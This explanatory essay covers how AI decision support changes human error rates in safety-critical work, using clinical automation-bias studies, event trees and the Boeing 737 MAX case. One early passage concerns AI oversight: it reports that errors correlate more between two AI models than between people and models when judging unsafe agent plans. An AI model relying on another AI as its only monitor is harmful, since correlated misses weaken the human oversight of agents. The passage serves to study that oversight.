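The mammography tool in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) had the opposite pattern, as it tended to miss the same cancers that clinicians missed. The paper reanalysed a trial in which 50 clinicians each read 180 cases with and without the tool, and sorted the 60 cancers by how many clinicians had missed them unaided. The tool correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only 4 of the 15 difficult ones. Most of the clinicians found about 90% of the easier group and 29% of the difficult group. These figures imply that a typical clinician and the tool would both miss roughly 14% of the cancers, compared with 8%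 if their misses were independent. The trial's organisers deliberately mixed easy and difficult cancers, so the gap could be different in ordinary screening.

A similar gap exists with newer AI. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) asked people and AI models to judge 3,957 items selected to be hard for AI, including whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Groups of three unassisted people were right on 62.5% of the items and the model Sonnet on 65.3%. Both were wrong on 22%, compared with the 13% expected if their errors were independent. Errors were more closely correlated between two AI models, Sonnet and Gemini (0.60), than between people and models (0.41). This suggests that a second AI may be a worse check on the first than a person.

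### Why separate tests are not enough

Suppose the terminal's engineers test the AI and the operator separately and learn a and u exactly. The operator could still miss every release that the AI misses, or none of them. The probability that both miss a release could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 0.05, even if working with the AI doesn't change the operator's behaviour. To narrow that range, the engineers have to measure m and i with the operator and the AI working together.

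Examples of AI misses are hard to collect in normal operation. With 2 releases a year and a miss rate of 0.05, the AI misses one release every ten years on average, so collecting twenty examples would take about 200 years. A simulator could produce twenty in a week, but an operator who sees the AI fail that often may stop trusting it.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, faced both problems. The tool had missed only about 16 cancers in the original trial, too few to estimate m. They assembled a new set of 60 cases with 30 cancers, 20 of which the tool had missed. So that clinicians would not notice the difference, they matched the new set to the earlier sets as closely as possible, including the number of cancers the tool marked correctly. Clinicians who used the tool found fewer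 of the cancers in the new set than a separate group who worked without it.

A test set like this has far more AI failures than normal work does, so its overall error rate is not a sound forecast. Strigini and his co-authors propose estimating a, m and i separately for each type of case, then weighting the results by how common each type is in practice. They illustrate this with invented figures that they consider realistic in size for mammography.

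| Cases | Share in practice | a | m | i | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.143 |
| Difficult | 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.605 |

The weighted average failure rate is 0.189. Suppose the developers can make the tool ten times more reliable on one type of case. Improving it on the easy cases, which are nine times as common, reduces the failure rate only to 0.187. Improving it on the difficult cases reduces the rate to 0.171, because the reader's success on those cases depends much more on whether the tool is right.

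The method's inventors acknowledge that a large gap between m and i is ambiguous. It might mean that the tool strongly influences the reader, or that the analyst has put easy and hard cases in the same category and the tool and the reader both fail on the hard ones without affecting each other. Telling these apart may take a much larger trial. The distinction matters because retraining the operator could help with over-reliance but would do little about a leak that no instrument shows clearly.

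### A sensor shared with the shutdown

So far the shutdown has failed independently of everything else. Suppose instead that one gas sensor feeds both the AI and the shutdown, and that this sensor causes a tenth of the shutdown's failures. On 0.1% of releases it reads nothing. The AI then stays silent, the shutdown never starts, and everything depends on an operator who misses 60% of releases when the AI is silent:

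Sensor fails: 2 × 0.001 × 0.6 = 0.0012

Sensor works: 2 × 0.0484 × 0.009 = 0.0009

The 0.0484 is the earlier 0.049 without the sensor failures, and 0.009 is the shutdown's failure rate from other causes. The total is 0.0021 accidents a year. The AI still misses 5% of releases, P is still 0.049 and the shutdown still fails 1% of the time, but the accident frequency has more than doubled and is now slightly higher than the 0.002 the terminal had with no AI.

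The same sensor fault was less dangerous before the company bought the AI, because the operator was watching his other gauges and missed only 10% of releases. Now, when the fault disables the shutdown, the AI also gives no alarm, and the operator wrongly assumes that nothing is wrong. If the shared sensor caused half of the shutdown's failures, there would be 0.0065 accidents a year, over three times as many as without the AI.

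The problem is worse if the operator's display also uses that sensor. A normal reading and the absence of an AI warning would look to the operator like two separate signs that nothing is wrong, although both came from one broken device. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses the term *correlation neglect* for treating agreement between overlapping sources as independent confirmation. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that a more capable AI can lower the accuracy of a person who makes this mistake, if the evidence overlaps enough.

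### Does testing the AI alone overstate the danger?

Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, thinks that safety tests are unfair to AI because they leave out the human. His target is LabSafety Bench, a test of how well AI models recognise hazards in scientific laboratories. By his account, its developers judged current models unsafe to deploy because they did not get above 70% accuracy in identifying hazards. Radpour replies that a laboratory would use the AI alongside a researcher, and that an accident then needs both to miss the same hazard. If the researcher spots 80% of hazards and the AI spots 70%, they miss

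0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06

or 6%, compared with 20% for the researcher alone. For a tired researcher on a night shift, who spots only half, the figure falls from 50% to 15%.

Like the original gas-terminal tree, this calculation assumes that misses are independent and that a person acts on every correct warning. The table varies how independent the misses are and keeps the other assumption.

| Researcher and AI | m | Hazards missed |
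|---|---|---|
| Never miss the same hazard | 0 | 0% |
| Miss hazards independently | 0.20 | 6% |
| AI misses everything the researcher misses | 0.67 | 20% |
| Researcher always defers to the AI | 1 | 30% |

If the AI misses every hazard the researcher misses, it adds nothing, and a researcher who always defers to it does worse than she would alone. Radpour calls correlated errors the most dangerous case and says the benefit depends on whether people act on the AI's prompts. But he also claims, without offering any measurement, that an advisory AI's errors remain "largely uncorrelated" with human lapses of attention. He argues that software doesn't get tired or develop tunnel vision. That is a good reason to expect fewer shared lapses, but both can still miss an obscure hazard. He cites medical research in which AI support cut diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. This is evidence that a person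 with AI support can do better than a person alone, but not that the person's errors and the AI's are independent.

Radpour also treats false alarms only as friction. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?*, argue that checking false prompts takes time and attention, so operators may search the rest of the evidence less thoroughly. They would then miss more, even if they did not trust the computer too much.

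Radpour is right that 70% accuracy in isolation does not make an AI dangerous to use. Even if the tired researcher deferred to it completely, she would miss 30% of hazards instead of 50%. But by the same reasoning, 95% accuracy in isolation would not make an AI safe to use. The 6% figure is a hypothesis to test on researchers and AI working together, which Radpour wants future benchmarks to measure.

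### When a team beats both its members

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, ask when a person with an AI is more accurate than either alone, which they call *synergy*. For each decision, they record whether the person's first judgement, the AI's advice and the final decision were right (1) or wrong (0), in that order, which gives eight *reliance patterns*. For example, 101 is a doctor who correctly rejects bad advice, and 010 is a doctor who keeps a wrong diagnosis although the AI has the right one.

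If the final decision never departs from an answer on which the person and the AI agree, synergy requires two conditions, which together are also sufficient:

- *Human correction*: Pr(101) > Pr(010). When the person overrules the AI, the person is usually right.
- *Algorithmic correction*: Pr(011) > Pr(100). When the person gives way to the AI, the AI is usually right.

The proof mostly consists of counting errors. The team is more accurate than the AI if it corrects more of the AI's errors than it adds, and the same condition applies to the person's errors. The count must also include any cases where people reject an answer that both they and the AI had reached. The result is useful because none of these quantities appears in an accuracy score for the AI or for the person.

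The gas terminal narrowly passes this test, with a failure rate of 0.049, compared with 0.05 for the AI and 0.10 for the operator.

Campagner and his co-authors then looked at seven medical studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. The last two columns show how many times clinicians kept their own answer when the AI disagreed.

| Study | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Final decision | Rightly kept (101) | Wrongly kept (010) |
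|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Endoscopy, small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |

The final decisions were better than the clinicians' first judgements in all seven studies, but better than both the clinicians and the AI in only three. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and human correction failed. The researchers call this a *dominance trap*, in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, so the team does worse than the AI would alone.

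Their own counts better fit a different explanation, that the unsuccessful teams would have done better by listening to the AI more. In the four unsuccessful studies, clinicians who were right when the AI was wrong gave up their answer only 9% to 15% of the time, compared with 36% in the successful colorectal study. Clinicians in the unsuccessful studies who were wrong when the AI was right kept their answer 59% to 84% of the time, compared with 23% in the colorectal study. (The colitis clinicians also kept their wrong answers 66% of the time, but they had started out more accurate than the AI.)

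Synergy is also a stricter standard than a safety engineer usually needs. A hospital that replaces unaided ECG reading with AI-assisted reading raises its accuracy from 59% to 66%, a worthwhile gain even though the AI alone scored 70%.

The colorectal study, with 21 doctors and 504 video clips, is large enough to show both sources of dependence. Before the doctors saw any advice, they and the AI were both wrong on 13% of decisions, about twice the 6% that independence would give. The doctors were wrong 48% of the time when the AI was wrong and 14% when it was right. After they saw the AI's answers, these rates became m = 0.58 and i = 0.055. Since the AI was wrong on 27% of decisions, the joint formula gives

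0.27 × 0.58 + 0.73 × 0.055 = 0.197

compared with an error rate of 0.23 for the doctors alone. The advice made them worse where it was wrong and better where it was right, and they came out ahead because it was right more often.

In all seven studies, clinicians committed to a diagnosis before they saw the AI's, so the AI could not have made their first look less careful. That safeguard is missing in a control room, where the AI runs all day and can make the operator less careful from the start.

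## What experiments show about operators who use AI advice

An operator who sees the AI's output from the start has no earlier judgement of their own to compare it with. In a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Morey, Rayo and Woods tested 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses in that position. Each participant reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and judged how likely the patient was to need emergency attention.

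### Nurses and misleading predictions

All participants saw charts of vital signs and laboratory results. In some conditions, an AI also gave the chance of an emergency as a percentage, annotated the most relevant data, or did both. Participants rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). Good performance meant high ratings for emergency patients and low ratings for the rest.

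The researchers express the AI's effect as a percentage of the gap between participants' average ratings of the two groups without AI. Suppose participants without AI gave emergency patients an average rating of 7 and other patients 3, a gap of 4 points. A 50% improvement would then be a shift of 2 points in the right direction, and a 100% deterioration would be a shift of 4 points in the wrong direction.

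Morey, Rayo and Woods report in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate. When the predictions were most misleading, participants did 96% to 120% worse than without AI, and consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa.

Participants made many of these mistakes by following the AI when it was wrong on cases that nurses handled easily without it. Testing the nurses and the AI separately would have suggested that they rarely fail on the same cases.

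Annotations did little to help, even when the annotated data did not support the prediction. Rayo told Ohio State University that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overrode everything else. Further analysis suggested that participants could not reliably tell good predictions from bad ones, so the researchers doubt that laziness explains the result. If they are right, telling operators to pay more attention would not solve the problem.

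Most of the participants were undergraduates, and only twelve were licensed nurses, too few to show much about experienced staff. The percentages also describe the best and worst predictions, not typical ones. Because participants gave ratings and made no decisions, the experiment measures neither m, the operator's failure rate when the AI is wrong, nor i, the failure rate when it is right. To get m from the experiment, someone would have to choose a cut-off, such as the rating at which a nurse calls the emergency team, and count how often participants' ratings fell on the wrong side of it.

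Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) summarises two minimum requirements that the paper proposes for AI in safety-critical work. Developers should evaluate people and AI together, and do so across the full range of AI performance, from strong to weak. Morey and his co-authors call their method for this *Joint Activity Testing*. In AI Frontiers, they warn against just patching each failure that a test reveals, because tests miss other failures and patches can introduce new ones. They concede that their method is slow and expensive.

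The second requirement is more useful to a risk analyst because they would estimate i and m by testing good and bad advice separately.

### Counting wrong answers

In *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, Kücking, Hübner and colleagues came closer to measuring m. They asked 210 nurses and physicians in Germany to judge from photographs whether the skin at the edge of chronic wounds showed maceration, a complication of healing. Each participant judged six images alone and then six with an AI recommendation. Half of the recommendations were wrong, and nobody had told the participants that this could happen.

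Participants without certified wound-care training agreed with 46% of the wrong recommendations, and those with training agreed with 29%. The average was about 39%. There were only two possible diagnoses, so anyone who accepted wrong advice gave a wrong answer. The agreement rate is therefore close to m, but not exact, because the researchers counted "not sure" as half an agreement.

Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, later analysed 1,338 decisions by 223 physicians and nurses on the same task. They found an odds ratio of 10, meaning that the odds of a right answer were ten times as high with correct advice as with wrong advice. The odds are the probability of a right answer divided by the probability of a wrong one. If clinicians are right 61% of the time with wrong advice, their odds are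 about 1.6 to 1. With correct advice the odds are then about 16 to 1, so they are right about 94% of the time. This rough calculation gives an m of 0.39 and an i of 0.06.

The calculation combines two reports and ignores the adjustments that the researchers made for differences between clinicians. But it does explain a puzzling part of their result, which is that introducing the AI had no clear overall effect. If half of the advice is wrong, the joint error formula gives

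0.5 × 0.39 + 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.225

*Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (Tajima) cites a related wound study by the same group, in which clinicians without AI were wrong about 21% of the time. So the harm and benefit of the AI nearly cancel out. If the AI were wrong only 5% of the time, and m and i stayed the same, the failure rate would fall to 7.7%. The average effect in an experiment like this depends heavily on how often the researchers choose to make the AI wrong.

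Training and experience helped, but less than good advice did. The odds ratio was 1.89 for longer work experience and 1.40 for a relevant qualification.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, found even higher values of m. They asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting how suspicious an image looks. A supposed AI suggested a rating for each one. It was right for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40. With correct suggestions, radiologists at all levels of experience rated about 80% of the images correctly. With wrong suggestions, inexperienced radiologists rated 20% correctly, moderately experienced ones 25% and very experienced ones 45%.

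These figures compare how the radiologists performed with wrong and correct AI suggestions, so they do not show how the radiologists would have performed alone. Some of the 80% may come from the AI's help. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the radiologists were responding to a simulated system rather than one that hospitals use.

### Misses on the same cases without AI

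In a pilot study published in *Radiology* in July 2026, a team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham compared how people read the same mammograms with and without AI, to see whether wrong advice changed their answers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers examined 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. The cases included 14 cancers that the tool had missed. The median reader found 71% of those cancers alone and 39% with the tool.

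This gives m = 0.61, compared with 0.29 when the same readers assessed the same cancers without AI. Case difficulty cannot explain the difference, because it was the same both times. Of these experiments, this experiment is the closest to the gas terminal, where the dangerous failure is the AI giving no warning.

The readers' eye movements changed much less than their answers. On the missed cancers they made 0.44 fixations a second instead of 0.47, and each lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. They may have looked at nearly as much of the image but been more willing to dismiss what they saw.

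Another possible explanation is that readers became more reluctant to call anything cancer in the second round. That would have led them to miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms, which is the pattern the team found. Readers cleared 39% of the healthy cases that the AI had wrongly flagged, compared with 21% in the first round. Since everyone worked without AI first, the order of the rounds could have contributed to this. A larger trial could vary the order.

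*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* avoids this problem by using separate groups. In its first experiment, 85 people classified tissue samples with help from a biased AI and 84 did so alone. On the ten samples where the AI was wrong, the assisted group made 2.21 errors on average and the unassisted group made 0.69. This gives m = 0.22, compared with an unaided error rate of 0.07.

The standard deviation in the assisted group was 3.17, which is larger than its mean. On a scale from 0 to 10, this indicates that some people made many errors while others made few or none. If an analyst uses the average of 0.22 for every operator, it may fit very few of them.

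| Experiment | Failure rate without AI | When the AI is wrong (m) | When the AI is right (i) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wound images, Kücking and colleagues | Not measured on the same images | 0.39 | About 0.06, inferred |
| Mammogram ratings, inexperienced, Dratsch and colleagues | Not given | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Mammogram ratings, very experienced, Dratsch and colleagues | Not given | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Missed cancers, AuntMinnie | 0.29 | 0.61 | Not given |
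| Tissue samples, *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* | 0.07 | 0.22 | Not given |

In a radiography experiment, wrong AI advice lowered accuracy less than correct advice raised it. Participants interpreted X-rays before and after they saw an AI's decision and a heatmap of the image areas behind that decision. According to *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Among students, accuracy rose by 13.0 points and fell by 9.6.

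On those numbers, the AI would have to be wrong in about 74% of cases before it did more harm than good, or 58% for students. This may be partly because participants had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's.

### The average effect of AI support

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis. They measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI, whichever did better alone (g = −0.23).

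*Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people supervise AI, notes that the losses were in decision tasks, while content creation showed gains. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both. The analysis found no overall effect when it included only experiments from 2022 and 2023. Most of the experiments used simple classifiers rather than recent models, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026).

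Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated their analysis for generative AI, pooling 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by a similar margin (g = 0.53), which would place the average person with AI above about 70% of people without it. The combination again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35), but only 171 of the comparisons included results for the AI alone.

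People gained most where the AI was stronger than they were, and where they and the AI divided the work. They also gained more when the AI gave explanations, though the nurses in the Ohio State experiment did not. Vaccaro and colleagues call these findings exploratory, because experiments that offer explanations may differ from the others in many ways. AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data for the new analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

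A risk analyst cannot take a usable number from either meta-analysis, because both combine speed, accuracy and creative quality and average over good and bad advice. Two systems with the same g could have very different values of m. Still, the results make it unlikely that the harm from wrong advice usually outweighs the benefit of right advice, at least in the kinds of tasks researchers choose to study.

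### Results from routine care

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) examines clinicians' use of AI with 9,938 real patients at one academic hospital in 2021 and 2022. An AI model, much like the tool in the nursing experiment, predicted which patients were getting worse. The intervention was associated with a reduction of 10.4 percentage points in the share of patients who needed a rapid response team, moved to intensive care or suffered a cardiopulmonary arrest.

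This is a large effect on important events, and the staff were working under real conditions. But the study was observational, so other differences between the patients could explain part of the effect. Two of the three events are also decisions by staff, who might call a rapid response team less often for reasons unrelated to the patient's health.

Other hospitals have reported benefits too. *Management and Prediction of Acute Pancreatitis Severity Using AI* cites a meta-analysis by Yuan and co-authors in which AI early-warning systems reduced deaths in hospital and within 30 days, although the patients and systems varied widely. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites prospective studies, including the MASAI trial, as evidence that AI can cut radiologists' workload in breast screening by up to 44% without reducing the number of cancers detected.

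These results don't contradict the experiments with misleading advice. Under the joint error formula, the overall benefit can be large even when m is very high, provided that the AI is seldom wrong. If 5% of the advice is wrong, a clinician with m = 0.80 and i = 0.02 fails only 5.9% of the time. But the patients whom the AI misses are much worse off than they would have been with an unaided clinician, and an overall detection rate doesn't show this.

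*Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, which is about detecting air around a collapsed lung, reviews evidence that junior doctors improve most with AI but may also be the most easily misled by it. In the paper's own data, however, emergency specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases. A hospital that gave the AI only to junior doctors would lose that benefit.

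### A simulated accuracy threshold

How accurate must an AI be before a nurse can safely use it? Tajima tried to answer this with a simulation, so the results below are calculations and not observations of nurses. The main model has a simple equation:

error = reliance × (1 − A)

where A is the AI's accuracy and reliance is the probability that the nurse follows it. Reliance rises with the AI's accuracy and the difficulty of the task, and falls with the nurse's experience.

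When a beginner does a complex task with an AI that is right 90% of the time, the model gives a reliance of about 0.94, and therefore an error rate of 0.94 × 0.10, or 9.4%. To keep errors below 10%, the AI must be at least 89% accurate. For an experienced nurse on a simple task, 81% is enough. Tajima considers an accuracy of 50% to 70% typical of general language models on complex clinical tasks, which would give beginners error rates of 26% to 41%. He cites 2024 benchmarks for this range, so current language models may well do better.

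The main equation assumes that a nurse who overrules the AI is always right, which makes i equal to zero. A second version drops this assumption:

error = R × (1 − A) + (1 − R) × (1 − p)

Here R is reliance and p is how often the nurse is right without following the AI. An experienced nurse on a simple task, with p = 0.8, would still err 8.6% of the time with a perfect AI, because she sometimes rejects its correct advice. If p is 0.7 or lower, no AI could bring the error rate below 10%.

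Both equations treat people as equally likely to follow good and bad advice, but Tajima cites an experiment in which 223 dermatologists relied more on correct advice than on incorrect advice. When he assumes that nurses catch some of the AI's mistakes, the accuracy required of the AI falls sharply. For a beginner on a complex task with a target of 20% errors, it drops from 0.78 to 0.52 if nurses catch enough mistakes.

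The weakest part of the model is its data. Tajima fitted the link between accuracy and reliance to nine averages from experiments in which 3,502 online workers predicted whether people would want a second meeting after a speed date. Most of these averages measure how often the workers' answers matched the AI's. Some workers would have given the same answer without the AI, so the model probably overstates how much they relied on it. Tajima assumed the effects of experience and difficulty. He says his thresholds are illustrative and the order of the groups matters more than the exact figures.

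### Change over months and years

A test that lasts an hour cannot show how years of good advice change an operator. The operator might check the AI less often, which would raise m, or lose the skill to do the job without it, which would raise the unaided failure rate u.

Evidence on the first comes partly from comparing AIs of different quality. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a better AI read applications less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. The effect seems weaker in the speed-dating experiments, where Tajima estimates that ten extra points of accuracy raise reliance by only two points. In both cases, a company that improves its AI cannot assume that m stays the same. Kücking and colleagues cite a study from outside healthcare in which a highly reliable system and long experience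 of using it increased trust and reduced performance.

The best-known evidence for a loss of skill comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI for some patients. In these examinations, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28% of patients before the change and 22% afterwards.

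The detection rate fell by about a fifth. If the same happened to a gas-terminal operator who used to notice 90% of releases unaided, he would notice 71%, and his miss rate would rise from 0.10 to 0.29. This would matter most when the AI was switched off for maintenance and the company believed the operator could still perform as well as before.

The study was observational and did not randomly assign patients or doctors to the two periods, so the later patients might have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors might have been busier. Because it measured doctors working without the AI, it provides evidence about u but not about m. Following doctors with and without access to AI over the same months would provide stronger evidence.

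### From the clinic to the control room

Most of these results come from clinical tasks, many of which involve images. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a guide for sonographers, treats even applying mammography results to ultrasound as an extrapolation, because nobody has exposed sonographers to deliberately wrong advice during a live scan. Applying them to a control room is a much larger extrapolation. AI Frontiers opens with imagined scenes, not experiments, in which the AI systems of an aircraft crew and a nuclear plant miss a developing danger.

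One difference between these experiments and the terminal is the kind of mistake involved. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes *commission errors*, in which someone follows wrong advice, from *omission errors*, in which someone fails to act because the AI did not prompt them. The wound and BI-RADS experiments gave people an explicit wrong answer to accept or reject. When the AI at the terminal misses something, the operator gets no message. The Nottingham pilot is closer to this, but its readers still knew they had a mammogram to judge, whereas the operator has to notice that there is something to judge.

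Dangerous events are also much rarer at the terminal. A participant in the wound experiment saw three wrong recommendations in six images, whereas the operator faces two releases a year and an AI that misses one in twenty. He has had far longer to get used to a reliable system, so his m could be higher than any figure from a short test. But he may have several independent instruments to check, while a radiologist sees only the image that the AI has already examined.

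The effect probably has the same direction in other settings, because it appears in nurses, doctors and people without medical training, and in tasks as different as assessing wounds and classifying tissue. Its size varies too much, from 0.22 to 0.80 for m alone, to copy a hospital value into a gas terminal's event tree.

### What happens to a fixed error rate

The first gas-terminal tree kept the operator's miss rate at 0.10 after the AI was added. In the two experiments that compared people with and without AI advice on the same cases, wrong advice multiplied their errors by 2.1 and 3.2. If the operator's miss rate rose by the same factors, m would be between 0.21 and 0.32, and the tree would give 0.0002 to 0.0003 accidents a year instead of 0.0001.

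The tree also assumed that the operator acts on every good warning. In the clinical experiments, the failure rate after correct advice ranged from about 0.06 to 0.20. Many of those errors involved difficult diagnoses, however, and closing a valve after an alarm should be easier.

An analyst can also make the opposite mistake by using 0.10 for the operator and the AI together, as the single-layer calculation did. The table compares both approaches with an operator for whom m is 0.32 and i is 0.02. The value of m is taken from the larger of the two factors, and the value of i is invented.

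| Treatment of the operator | Probability that operator and AI fail | Accidents per year |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed 0.10, independent of the AI | 0.005 | 0.0001 |
| m = 0.32 and i = 0.02 | 0.035 | 0.0007 |
| Fixed 0.10 for operator and AI together | 0.10 | 0.002 |

For this operator, the first fixed estimate is seven times too low and the other is almost three times too high.

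## Organisational decisions in two accidents

Even an accurate value for m, the operator's failure rate when the AI is wrong, applies only to the conditions in which it was measured. Managers can later change m without changing the AI, for example by cutting training or leaving one person on a shift. US investigators examined decisions of this kind in two cases, the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX and the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car. The airliner's control function was conventional automation without AI, and the car's AI did the driving while a person supervised, so neither case strictly involved an AI-assisted system.

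### How safeguards weaken after approval

Most jobs leave people some freedom in how they do the work. Rasmussen (1997) argues in *Risk management in a dynamic society* that workers use this freedom to find easier methods, while managers press for cheaper ones. He compares the many small variations in how people work to the random motion of gas molecules. Pressure to reduce effort and cost turns these variations into a steady drift towards the limit of safe operation.

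A company quickly notices when it is losing money or when its staff cannot cope with the workload, but it may not notice when it is close to the limit of safe operation. This is especially true if it has several safeguards, because when one weakens, the others still prevent accidents and the change has no visible effect. Rasmussen expects safeguards in such systems to deteriorate over time if cost pressure dominates. He adds that whether one person's action is safe depends on what other people have done to the remaining safeguards.

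The gas terminal can illustrate this. At approval, the event tree with independent misses gave 0.0001 accidents a year. Suppose the maintenance manager saves money by testing the automatic shutdown every two years instead of every year. By the usual approximation for equipment, its failure probability doubles from 0.01 to 0.02. In another department, the operations manager gives the operator a second panel to watch, and his miss rate when the AI is silent doubles from 0.10 to 0.20:

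2 × 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.02 = 0.0004 accidents a year

Each manager would calculate 0.0002, believing that the other safeguard is unchanged. The true figure is four times the approved one, but the terminal could run for decades without an accident that reveals the discrepancy.

One of Rasmussen's examples is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. Equipment added at the shipyard, overloaded lorries and excess passengers had made the ship less stable. Managers had also put the crew under time pressure and transferred the ship to a port with a different berth, which changed the docking procedure. The people who made these decisions worked in different departments and companies, and none of them could easily see how the decisions combined.

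His evidence comes largely from disasters, including Bhopal and Chernobyl, so it reveals little about how many companies drift in this way without an accident, or stop drifting. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a later computer simulation that reproduced the drift under a variety of scenarios. This shows that his account is coherent, but the simulation was built from his assumptions, so it is not independent evidence that real organisations behave like this.

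Rasmussen would keep probabilistic risk assessment, but he wants companies to treat its assumptions as specifications and check them for as long as the plant runs. At the terminal, the company would monitor both the annual shutdown test and the 0.10 assumed for the operator. He thinks checking the assumptions is easier than making the original prediction, because a company can collect data on its own staff once the plant is running.

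### What Boeing assumed about its pilots

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX 8s. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, took part in both foreign investigations and examined how Boeing had obtained approval for the design. It published its findings in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019).

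The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, to bring the nose down. MCAS followed a fixed rule. It acted when the autopilot was off, the flaps were retracted and the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, exceeded a threshold. A high reading from either of two sensors was enough. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

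Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS acted when it should not. Among other things, it assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, would need no exceptional skill or strength to counter it, and would immediately trim the aircraft to relieve the force on the controls. It also assumed that if the stabiliser kept moving, they would follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes switching off its electric motor. Boeing used the same assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with rules and guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies US aircraft.

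On this basis, Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", which ranks below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The major class covers effects such as reduced control or a heavier workload for the crew. A hazard's class determines the requirements for equipment, procedures and training, so Boeing had to show that the systems supporting MCAS met the requirements for a major hazard, which are weaker than those for the two higher classes.

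The gas-terminal operator's fixed credit lowered the estimated likelihood of an accident, whereas Boeing's assumption about the pilots lowered the severity assigned to the hazard, because a fault that pilots promptly correct does little harm. The lower severity then allowed a higher likelihood. Nobody had to estimate the chance that the pilots would fail to respond, and the classification in effect treated it as negligible.

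### Simulator tests without the other alerts

Boeing tested the assumption in an engineering simulator, where pilots experienced a stabiliser movement like the one MCAS would produce. They could see the trim wheel turning, feel the heavier controls and watch the nose drop. Boeing told NTSB investigators that it wanted to evaluate how pilots responded to the movement, regardless of its cause.

A false angle-of-attack reading could trigger MCAS, but it also set off the *stick shaker*, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and made the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagree. The simulator tests included none of these other effects, so Boeing learned how pilots responded to a moving stabiliser alone, not how they would respond to the several apparent problems that the likely fault would cause at once.

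In the notation of the multiplication rule, A is an unwanted MCAS activation and B is the crew's failure to correct it in time. The tests concerned p(B given A) for activations without other alerts. The following numbers are invented. Suppose crews fail once in 1,000 activations of that kind, but once in 10 when a sensor fault causes the other alerts as well, and sensor faults cause 90% of activations. The overall probability is

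0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0901

or about ninety times what the simulator would suggest. As with the shared gas sensor at the terminal, one fault affected two things that the analysis treated separately.

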